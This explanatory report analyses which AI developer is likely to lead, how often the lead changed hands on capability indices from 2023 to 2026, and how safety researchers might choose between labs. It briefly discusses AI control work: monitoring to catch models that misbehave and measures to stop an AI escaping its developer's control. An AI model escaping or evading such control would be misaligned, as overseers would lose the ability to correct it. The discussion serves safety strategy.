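# Predicting which AI developer will lead, and what it costs safety researchers to back the wrong one

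## Why it matters to safety researchers which developer leads

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims nobody intended. Universities, non-profits and government institutes do some of this work. Much of the rest happens inside developers, also called labs, which are the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

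An inside researcher, meaning a safety researcher employed by a developer, can work on models that outsiders never see and can influence how the company trains and uses them. The researcher has much less influence over other companies. Somebody who joins OpenAI to make the most powerful AI systems safer is therefore betting, in part, that OpenAI will build them. If Anthropic or Google builds them instead, some of the work will have been done at the wrong company.

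### The developers

Few developers are candidates to lead. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), an interview study of 25 AI researchers, uses "frontier AI company" for only five firms: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. OpenAI makes the GPT models and launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Meta, which owns Facebook, makes the Muse models. xAI, Elon Musk's company (called SpaceXAI in recent press reports), makes Grok.

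Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, was formed by merging two Google AI groups. One was DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google bought four years later for a reported £400 million, according to The Next Web. The other was the Brain team, which Jeff Dean had co-founded. Google merged them under Hassabis on 20 April 2023. In a note to staff, published by Google DeepMind (2023), he said they needed to work faster and make decisions more simply. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. People who had chosen one group over the other now worked for the same organisation, with new managers and new priorities, so their earlier choice in effect no longer applied.

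The main Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Baidu, Tencent and Xiaomi. Their models trail the American ones, though by some measures not by much. Arena ranks models publicly by users' blind votes between pairs of answers. In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, its highest-ranked Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, in 20th place with 1,487 points against 1,526 for the top model, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Arena's points work like chess ratings, and by the usual formula a 39-point gap means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 56 times in 100. The revenue gap is much larger. China's six leading firms have about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to *Leading AI companies*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry.

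### What safety researchers do inside a developer

Safety researchers inside an AI company test new models for dangerous abilities, train them to behave as intended, and build monitoring meant to catch models that misbehave anyway. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris, who works on safety techniques at Redwood Research, groups the work they can do by purpose. They can gather concrete evidence of risk, which may persuade their company to take it more seriously. They can put in place measures that make it harder for an AI to escape the company's control. Or they can do alignment research, the attempt to make a model whose aims people can trust, until they have one they would be comfortable handing decisions over to.

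People disagree about how much a small safety team can achieve inside a company. Shlegeris imagines ten worried people at an otherwise careless company, which gives them perhaps 3% of its computing power on condition that their measures take few resources and don't get in anyone's way. Several readers replied that this was too optimistic. One put the share closer to 0.3% and argued that almost every useful safety measure disrupts other people's work. The dispute is relevant to choosing an employer, because that choice matters only to the extent that researchers inside a company can change what it does.

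### Takeoff and the critical period

The argument that it matters a great deal which developer leads starts from a feedback loop, in which AI helps build better AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with programming tools. An AI that writes code helps its makers finish their software a little sooner, which means it does, say, 1% of the work of building the next AI. A better one might do 5% or 50%, and an AI that could do anything a person can would do all of it.

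Research speeds up most in the last part of that climb. If AI did a share *s* of the research instantly, people would need only 1 − *s* of the time they needed before, so research would go 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That is 1.01 times as fast at a share of 1%, twice at 50% and ten times at 90%, with no upper limit as the share nears 100%. Real research would speed up less than this, because experiments still take time and computing power however clever the experimenter is.

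Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any person, and a fast takeoff is one that takes months or less. This measure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who, according to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, classifies takeoffs by the calendar time between the two milestones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, one of several that *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* compares. On his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be a drastic change. The word "slow" is also misleading because, as *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues,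 Christiano's followers use it to mean smooth, and a smooth takeoff could finish sooner than a jumpy one. Calendar time is what matters to a researcher choosing an employer, so "fast" and "slow" refer to calendar time from here on.

The critical period is the stretch in which AI systems take over AI research and the leader's safety decisions matter most. Its length determines how many companies' decisions matter. Suppose two developers are three months apart. If the rise to far superhuman AI takes five years, both companies have comparable systems for nearly all of it. If the rise takes three months, the leader has finished by the time its rival starts. During those months the leader alone decides whether its models may train their successors without supervision, how closely anyone watches them, and whether a worrying test result is reason enough to stop. Even if the rival had far better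 safety practices, it would be applying them to weaker systems after the leader had made the important decisions. If the two companies were only a few weeks apart, the practices of both would matter, and those of other companies would matter much less.

A fast takeoff would not necessarily concentrate power in one developer, since several could conceivably stay level during it. CeSIA's AI safety textbook treats the speed of a takeoff and the concentration of power among AI systems as separate questions. People also disagree about whether a small lead would grow during a takeoff.

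The choice of employer matters less in a slow takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the slightly worse AI first, and it will already have changed the world by the time the better one arrives. Several developers could stay close together throughout, in which case a researcher at the fourth-placed company would be studying systems much like the leader's. Good safety methods would also have time to spread, and people would have time to change jobs. Shlegeris, however, thinks it very likely that at least some companies will be careless if many run powerful AI at once. It would then still matter a good deal whether the careless ones had any safety staff.

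There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant.

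METR also warned that it tests models on tasks that are easy to check, which may make them look more capable than they are. Naam makes a similar but much stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI that the length of real research tasks models can reliably finish grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than fast-takeoff forecasts predicted. Both findings could be right, because they concern different companies and different kinds of task. Naam says that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

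### Three meanings of "the leader"

"The leader" usually means the developer with the best released model, which anyone can check once the measure is specified. In November 2026, three measures gave three different leaders. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a score that combines several tests, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Arena's overall ranking. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 professional tasks, but judged it poor at software engineering.

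Timing explains part of the disagreement. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the three models to 9, 10 and 17 November, so the Arena ranking for 9 to 15 November closed before GPT-6.2 Astra was released. The rest arises because the tests measure different things. A claim that a developer leads therefore needs a date and a measure. Unless qualified, "leader" here means the developer whose best model is the most capable at a given time on a stated measure. This report often refers to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI calculates by statistically combining results from many benchmarks.

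A developer's best internal model may be considerably better than anything it sells. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic, with training runs that ended between July and October 2026. Infobae reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company had earlier published a 1.7-times speed-up in its progress, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 times when it included the newest unreleased models.

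Outsiders cannot rank developers by these internal models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well each of the company's models, before any later training, predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. Developers normally keep this measure private. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the 13 models in the data and finds that the score has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The chart of these scores also includes an internal model, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets as a further step beyond GPT-6.2. But no other lab's figures are available, according to *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (Hindustan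 Times). Even if they were, they might not be enough to rank the labs, because labs train on different data and split text into pieces differently, and the measure misses whatever a model gains in later training.

Anthropic opened its records to METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This motive is reasonable, and it applies most strongly to whichever company is ahead.

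The gap between released and internal models may widen. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and AI research for themselves. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that selling such a system would help competitors. In ten, researchers pointed out that computing power used to serve customers is not available for research. Others, also in ten interviews, saw strong pressure to release these systems because developers need revenue and investors. One of them, a startup founder, thought that holding back a good model was too expensive for secrecy to last. The interviews date from the summer of 2025, and only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, so the counts are a poor guide to what the field believes, and the reasons on each side are more useful.

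An inside researcher is betting on the eventual leader, meaning the developer ahead when AI research becomes automated, rather than on whoever has the best released or internal model now. Nobody can observe yet which developer that will be, and there may be no clear moment when automation arrives. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. If automation arrives in stages over a year or two, one developer could be ahead at the start of that period and another at the end.

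### Four answers and what divides them

Safety researchers who do not know which developer will lead have four broad options. They can concentrate, joining the developer most likely to lead in the hope that enough of them there will shape its decisions. They can spread out, so that whichever developer leads already has some safety staff. They can make their work portable by focusing on methods, tools and findings that other developers can use. Or they can move later, working wherever they are most useful now and joining the leader once it is clear who that is.

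Whether safety researchers should concentrate at one developer, spread out across several, or plan to move later depends first on whether anyone can forecast the eventual leader. Concentrating makes sense only if the forecast is good, and spreading out appeals mainly to people who think it is not. The choice also depends on whether a fast takeoff would lock in one developer's lead. If it would, a researcher who plans to move later has to do so before the takeoff starts, perhaps on evidence no better than today's. Finally, the choice depends on how much a researcher loses by picking the wrong developer. The losses include safety work that the eventual leader cannot use, the months a newcomer needs to become effective, and sometimes the time spent waiting out a non-compete, a contract term that bars departing employees from joining a rival for a set period. Where these losses are small, a researcher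 can pick an employer on other grounds and move later if the choice proves wrong.

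## How often the lead changed hands, 2016 to 2026

Nobody has applied a single measure to the whole decade. Epoch AI's standard index data start in January 2023, although it used older data for two earlier analyses, and it regards GPT-4 as the first frontier model in the standard data. For the seven years before GPT-4, the record is a list of achievements by companies with different goals.

### 2016 to 2022

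In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one. Earlier programs had played Go badly because the game has too many possible continuations to search. AlphaGo narrowed the search with neural networks that had learned from human games and from games it played against itself. OpenAI had been founded only three months before the match. A researcher who wanted to join the leading AI developer that spring would almost certainly have chosen DeepMind.

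The next big advance came in 2017, when a team elsewhere in Google published the transformer, a neural network design in which every word of a passage can draw directly on every other word. Anyone could use the design, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) and could pick up a new task from a few examples. Later that year DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could determine them. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, but did not offer it to the public that year. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November.

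By the end of 2022, DeepMind had the best results in games and biology, and Google had invented the design everyone was using and trained PaLM, a language model three times the size of GPT-3. But OpenAI had the product people used, and PaLM's size did not give Google the lead. In Epoch AI's data, the largest version of PaLM's successor, PaLM 2, scores 114.7 for May 2023. GPT-4, which had been available for two months by then, scores 126.2.

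*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared companies by research publications, citations, the size of their training runs and their contributions to the algorithms behind large language models. Google, OpenAI and Meta did best overall, while Tencent and Baidu had less influence by many of the measures. Newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had matched or overtaken Google in the size of their training runs. None of these measures shows directly how good a company's models were, since citations favour companies that publish a lot and the size of a training run is only an input. The study is better evidence that a few American companies were ahead of everyone else than of how those companies ranked against each other.

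### How Epoch's index works

Epoch AI assumes in its index that a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, all reflect one underlying ability, much as designers of intelligence tests assume about a person's answers. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates ability to expected score. The curve has a difficulty *d*, the ability at which a model is expected to score 50%, and a slope *a*, which determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A model of ability *c* should score 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*))).

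Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. Models with abilities of 150 and 155 should score 50% and 73%, a gap that is easy to see. Models with abilities of 170 and 175 should score 98.2% and 99.3%, and a few badly written questions could hide that gap. A benchmark therefore stops being useful for comparing models once they get good at it, which is why Epoch combines many benchmarks and keeps adding harder ones.

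Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that have never taken the same test, provided that other models have taken tests in common with both. A new result for one model can therefore change the scores of the others. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum. When Epoch launched the index, it noted that a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time.

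Epoch acknowledges weaknesses in its index. Developers report some of the scores themselves and may choose flattering ones, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. It has no similar remedy when developers train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. A model that is excellent at one specialised job can get a low score. Epoch also needs results from at least four benchmarks before it scores a model, so a new model can be on sale for some days before it is ranked. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the post that ProPakistani quotes about the model taking first place is dated 16 June.

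### Ten lead changes in three and a half years

A lead change happens when one developer takes first place from another, and a spell is an unbroken stretch in which one developer leads. The best-known figures for Epoch's index are for models, so they also count each time a developer replaced its own best model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model had changed 17 times since February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

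Counting by model in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026 gives the same results. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, 17 models took first place and held it for a median of 48 days. But in eight of the 17 cases one OpenAI model displaced another, which makes no difference to a researcher choosing an employer, so the table below leaves those eight out. It adds GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September and which Epoch scored at 167.

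| Start of spell | Developer | Model that took the lead | Margin over previous leader (points) | Length of spell (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | n/a | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 6.6 | 200 |
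| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 2.4 | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 86 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | about 4.5 | end not known |

The lead changed ten times, and the ten completed spells in the lead lasted a median of 85 days. OpenAI led on 80% of the 1,269 days from GPT-4's release to GPT-6 Astra's, Anthropic on 17% and Google on 3%. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers never led. GPT-4's long run accounts for part of OpenAI's share, which drops to 73% if the count starts with Claude 3 Opus.

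Every change of leader involved OpenAI. Anthropic took first place from it three times and Google twice, and OpenAI regained it each time after 16 to 86 days. OpenAI's own completed periods in first place lasted 72 to 352 days, so the median of 85 days describes neither OpenAI nor its rivals well. On this index, OpenAI usually led for long periods with short interruptions.

Leaving OpenAI's "Pro" models out of Epoch's data changes none of the ten dates, even though several of them set records and they use more computing power on each answer than the standard versions do. The standard GPT-5.2 also passed Gemini 3 Pro on 11 December 2025, although by only a quarter of a point.

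It is less clear who led after 3 September. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5* lists a best score on the index of 173 by the middle of November 2026, but does not name the model that earned it. Epoch's revisions had raised some older scores by a point or two in the meantime, but a rise of six points almost certainly means that a newer model, from OpenAI or a rival, had passed GPT-6 Astra. The long-run shares change little either way. OpenAI would have led on 75% of the days up to the end of November if it lost the lead the day after Astra's release and never regained it, and on 82% if it kept the lead throughout.

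The same page shows that models can fall behind quickly even when their developers do not. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of the 148 models Epoch tracked when Anthropic released it in November 2025. A year later it ranked 61st of 240.

### How uncertain first place is

Most of these lead changes were too small to be sure they happened. Epoch refits the index on 500 resampled versions of its data and publishes a 90% interval around each score. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with a score of 162.48 (interval 159.33 to 165.76), against 161.71 (158.95 to 164.88) for GPT-5.5 Pro. The two intervals mostly overlap.

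Fable 5's 0.77-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro means it had roughly a 61% chance of being the more capable model on Epoch's measure, if the errors in the two scores are independent. A 90% interval is about 3.3 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviations are about 1.95 points for Fable 5, 1.8 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 2.7 for the difference between their scores. The errors are probably not independent, because both models took many of the same tests, so the true chance could be somewhat different. By the same method, Claude 3 Opus had about a 54% chance of really having overtaken GPT-4 in February 2024.

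Only one of the nine lead changes in Epoch's September data was big enough that the old and new leaders' intervals did not overlap. It came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Since then the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. An error of three points either way, which is typical for recent models, therefore equals about eleven weeks of progress, only a week less than the median spell in the lead.

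Epoch's revisions have also changed past rankings. In mid-June 2026, ProPakistani reported Fable 5 ahead by 161 to 160. The table Epoch AI published soon afterwards has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.29 to 161.00, and the September data has Fable 5 ahead again. In the version with GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, Anthropic never led in 2026, OpenAI's share of days in the lead rises to 87%, and there are only eight lead changes.

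An earlier revision changed the date when Google's lead ended. In data that Epoch AI published around the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.03, so Google still appeared to lead. Epoch had not yet scored GPT-5.2 Pro separately, and its later figures date the end of Google's lead to 11 December. In the same older data, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is ahead of OpenAI's o3. Unless the stronger o3-pro also beat Grok 4 in that edition, xAI led for four weeks until GPT-5 arrived, which would bring the total to twelve. The count is therefore ten on the September data, but could reasonably be anything from eight to twelve.

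### Other rankings have other leaders

Arena's ranking has little in common with Epoch's index, which requires scores from 0 to 1 and so leaves out chess-style ratings such as Arena's. ITHome, which publishes a weekly summary of Arena, warns that Arena's votes reflect users' subjective preferences, not absolute ability, and that models with overlapping margins of error should count as tied.

Different developers often lead on the two measures. Google was first on Arena at the end of January 2026 and Anthropic at the end of February, while OpenAI led in both months in Epoch's September data. In the week of 31 August to 6 September, when OpenAI took the lead on Epoch's index with GPT-6 Astra, ITHome listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on Arena with 1,507 points. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier, was second with 1,505. By Arena's formula, the two-point gap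 means voters prefer Fable 5 to Opus 4.6 about 50.3% of the time. On Epoch's index, the same two models are 7.5 points apart, about half a year of progress at the frontier.

Both results can be right, because two good answers to an everyday question may look much the same to the person who asked, even if one of the models could solve a much harder problem. A safety researcher who wants to know which developer is closest to automating research should probably give more weight to hard tests than to Arena. Arena does have the advantage that developers cannot game it by training on the questions of a fixed test.

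The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is more like Epoch's, but the two have also disagreed. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Opus 4.6 ranked first, based on ten tests, but that its lead might last only until Artificial Analysis finished testing the OpenAI model. In Epoch's data, GPT-5.3 Codex is 1.2 points ahead. In September, Epoch's index had GPT-6 Astra about 4.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, while Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra tied with the newer Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points. Astra reached that score at about 40% of Fable 5.1's cost per task, so a buyer might have called it the leader.

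On Arena's overall ranking, the lead passed from Anthropic to Google at about the start of October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took first place with 1,509 points on 27 September, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon overtook it four days later with 1,525, according to 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*. Gemini 4 Carbon replaced Argon on 29 October. That made two changes of model at the top in under two months and one change of developer. These were the leaders in late November:

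| Measure | Leader | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, overall | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 1,527 |
| Arena, front-end web development | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | 1,822 |
| AgentArena Index, for multi-step tasks | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | 1,453 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | 65 |
| GDPx, professional tasks | OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) | first of those tested |
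| Epoch Capabilities Index (mid-November) | Developer not identified | 173 |

The Arena figures come from ITHome's summary for 23 to 29 November. Google's models held the top three places in the overall ranking, so its lead did not depend on Gemini 4 Carbon alone. Carbon's score had a margin of error of ten points either way because it had only 4,255 votes. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, was eighth, one point below Claude Opus 4.6, which by then was more than nine months old.

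PYMNTS reported the Artificial Analysis score of 65 when Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards, and Artificial Analysis (2026) called it the second-best model on the index. GDPx has a different leader partly because its makers chose its contents differently. Kan and colleagues left out industries such as government and real estate and picked fields in which they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and AI research. That choice is relevant to anyone who thinks automated AI research will decide the race, although the 206 tasks cover eleven fields, an average of fewer than 20 each.

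### Models that the rankings leave out

Epoch's index and Arena cover only models that developers choose to release, or at least to submit for testing. The delay between having a model and releasing it has been long enough to decide who led. Google first led Epoch's index from 31 March to 16 April 2025. OpenAI then took the lead by releasing o3, which it had announced almost four months earlier, on 20 December 2024. OpenAI kept working on o3 before the release, so the December version differed from the one Epoch scored. Even so, Google may have led during those 16 days only among models that people could buy.

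Anthropic similarly held back a model in 2026. It announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partners in its Project Glasswing programme were already using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch also reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. The timing suggests that the model was a real advance, though it does not prove that Mythos found the bugs. Epoch's September table omits Claude Mythos Preview and has OpenAI leading without a break from December 2025 until 9 June 2026. If Mythos was as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic's lead began about two months earlier than the table shows.

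In October 2026, as The Next Web reported, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. OpenAI cautioned that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. Strong mathematics also need not mean strong general ability, and without a general score we cannot tell whether the model would have ranked first. In November, PYMNTS reported that OpenAI was restricting GPT-6 Cyber, which had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers. Such restrictions are likely to affect the most capable models first, because those models are the most dangerous if misused.

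Anthropic's private version of the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, according to *Epoch AI*, a profile of Epoch's work. Too few tests link the private scores to the public ones for a direct comparison, so the private scores can show how fast Anthropic is improving but not whether it is ahead of OpenAI.

Released models also give a distorted picture of how lead changes happen. A developer often releases a new model soon after a rival does, so the lead appears to change on release day even though both models had existed for weeks or months. Some of the short spells in the table may reflect little more than release schedules. The true lead, counting internal models, may have changed hands less often than the table suggests. It may also have changed more often, since outsiders would not have noticed a lead that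 a company gained and lost before releasing anything.

### How far Chinese developers trail

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The September 2026 data suggest that the lag has stayed in that range. It can be measured by counting the days from the release of each record-setting American model until a Chinese model equalled it. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max matched Gemini 3 Pro after 182 days. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.3, was the first Chinese model to match GPT-5.2 Pro, after 217 days, and GPT-5.3 Codex, after 161. No Chinese model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro by 1 September, 180 days after its release. In the early reasoning era, Chinese developers came closest to the frontier in January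 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-mini after 130 days.

A second method estimates the lag by dividing the gap in points by the number of points the frontier gains each year. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out, it was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, or a little over four months at 14 points a year. Seven weeks later, GPT-6 Astra widened the gap to almost ten points, or about eight months. The lag grows suddenly whenever an American developer releases a much better model and shrinks when a Chinese developer does, so a single estimate is weak evidence of the trend.

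Arena shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Between the first week of September and the last full week of November, Kimi K3's score barely changed, from 1,489 points to 1,488, but it fell from 12th place to 22nd. Its distance from first place grew from 18 points to 39 because newer models scored higher.

Many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. But Alibaba sells access to its best Qwen models without publishing the weights, so the lag of open models is a different measure from the lag of Chinese models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the open models' average lag since January 2026 at four months and eight points on Epoch's index. Epoch also sees some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, open models, including the Chinese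 ones, are further behind than these scores suggest.

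## The case for concentrating researchers at one developer

The argument for concentrating safety researchers at one developer has two versions, which differ on how to pick the company.

### The likeliest leader or the safest developer

In the first version of the argument, researchers should join the developer most likely to be ahead when AI research becomes automated, because its decisions will matter most. They could have more influence over those decisions as a larger group. A careless developer might ignore the ten worried employees Shlegeris imagined, but it would find a hundred harder to ignore. The developer's attitude to safety matters little in this version, and a careless developer may even need the researchers more.

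In the second version, researchers should join the developer with the best safety culture and help it lead, or at least set a standard that its rivals have to match. Safety culture means the habits and priorities that determine what staff do when safety takes extra time or money. These researchers rely less on forecasting who will lead because they are trying to change it.

The two versions can recommend different companies. A researcher who followed Epoch's index would have picked OpenAI for most of the time since March 2023. Those who cared most about safety culture have tended to pick Anthropic. Xu (2024), an alignment researcher at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, suggested in *Mark Xu's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that too many safety researchers had picked Anthropic and that Google DeepMind needed more. He thought one cause was that Anthropic's stronger safety culture made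 it a more pleasant place to work. He had also heard second-hand that many people joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind. If so, some of the existing concentration came about without anyone deciding that it was a good idea.

### Anthropic's argument for staying near the frontier

Most of the second version rests on an argument that Anthropic made about itself. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company explained that it exists largely because it believes safety research has to be done on frontier models, the most capable ones of their day. It gave four reasons:

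- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
- Researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow.
- If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will have to come from large models.

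Anthropic acknowledged that a company that builds frontier models to study them may hasten the dangerous technology it worries about, while one that falls far behind will do its safety research too slowly. It cited the first version of Claude as an example of how it handled this difficult trade-off. It trained the model in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began offering Claude to customers once the gap between the model and the best public ones had narrowed. Anthropic added that research was not enough, because somebody also had to build an organisation that could quickly put new safety methods into real systems.

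Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* that the company's safety work depends on frontier models, and that a shortage of computing power, a botched training run or a missed change in methods could each hold that work back. Anthropic called its strategy a "calculated bet" in another statement, which kouteiheika quoted on Hacker News. The company reasoned that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

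These arguments support being near the frontier, but they do not show that Anthropic has to be first. A developer three months behind could do nearly all the research that Anthropic described in 2023. The case for helping Anthropic lead also depends on the leader's decisions mattering much more than the runner-up's, which is most plausible in a fast takeoff. The "calculated bet" also assumes that powerful AI would arrive at about the same time without Anthropic.

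### What researchers gain from working together

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, defended concentration in a reply to Xu. He suggested that the benefits of having many strong researchers in one place might compound, because they learn from each other and criticise each other's work.

Suppose two developers are equally likely to lead, and only work done at the leader counts. A hundred researchers could all join one company or split evenly between the two. If doubling a team exactly doubles its output, the two plans are equally good on average. If doubling a team multiplies its output by 2.3, concentrating yields 15% more on average, because a 50% chance of 2.3 times the output averages 1.15 times. But concentrating also carries an even chance that all the work is done at the wrong company. If doubling a team less than doubles its output, the researchers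 should split.

Hubinger's second argument was about resources. He guessed that Anthropic gave its safety teams substantially more computing power per researcher than DeepMind did, though he was not sure. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* offers some anecdotal support, reporting from personal contacts that some safety researchers at DeepMind have had more difficulty getting resources. The post also estimates how much of each company's research concerns safety. It finds that OpenAI does better than its reputation, though the companies' margins of error overlap or nearly do.

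His third argument was that a smaller company is easier to influence. DeepMind is part of a much larger and more bureaucratic organisation, so a researcher there may find it hard to change a decision. Anthropic has grown a great deal since 2024, so this advantage has probably shrunk. Olson complains in a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that Anthropic and OpenAI spend a tiny amount on safety staff compared with what they spend on making their systems more powerful. Even a safety team that is large by the standards of the field can be a small minority of its company.

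Xu had conceded that safety work at DeepMind involved more politics and might therefore be less productive. He thought this mattered most for people whose impact comes mainly through their own research, which he considered possible but not very plausible. Hubinger thought that research productivity probably mattered more than influence. This disagreement matters more than the details about either company, because researchers who expect to contribute through papers and methods should go where the research goes best, while those who expect to change a company's decisions have to ask which company's decisions most need changing.

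### Weakest links and minimum sizes

Another reply in the thread, by the commenter kave, said the case for concentration depends on whether safety at a developer is more like an O-ring or more like Swiss cheese. An O-ring is a rubber seal, and the failure of one destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although the rest of the shuttle was sound. In an O-ring process, everything has to work. In the Swiss-cheese picture, each safety measure is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up.

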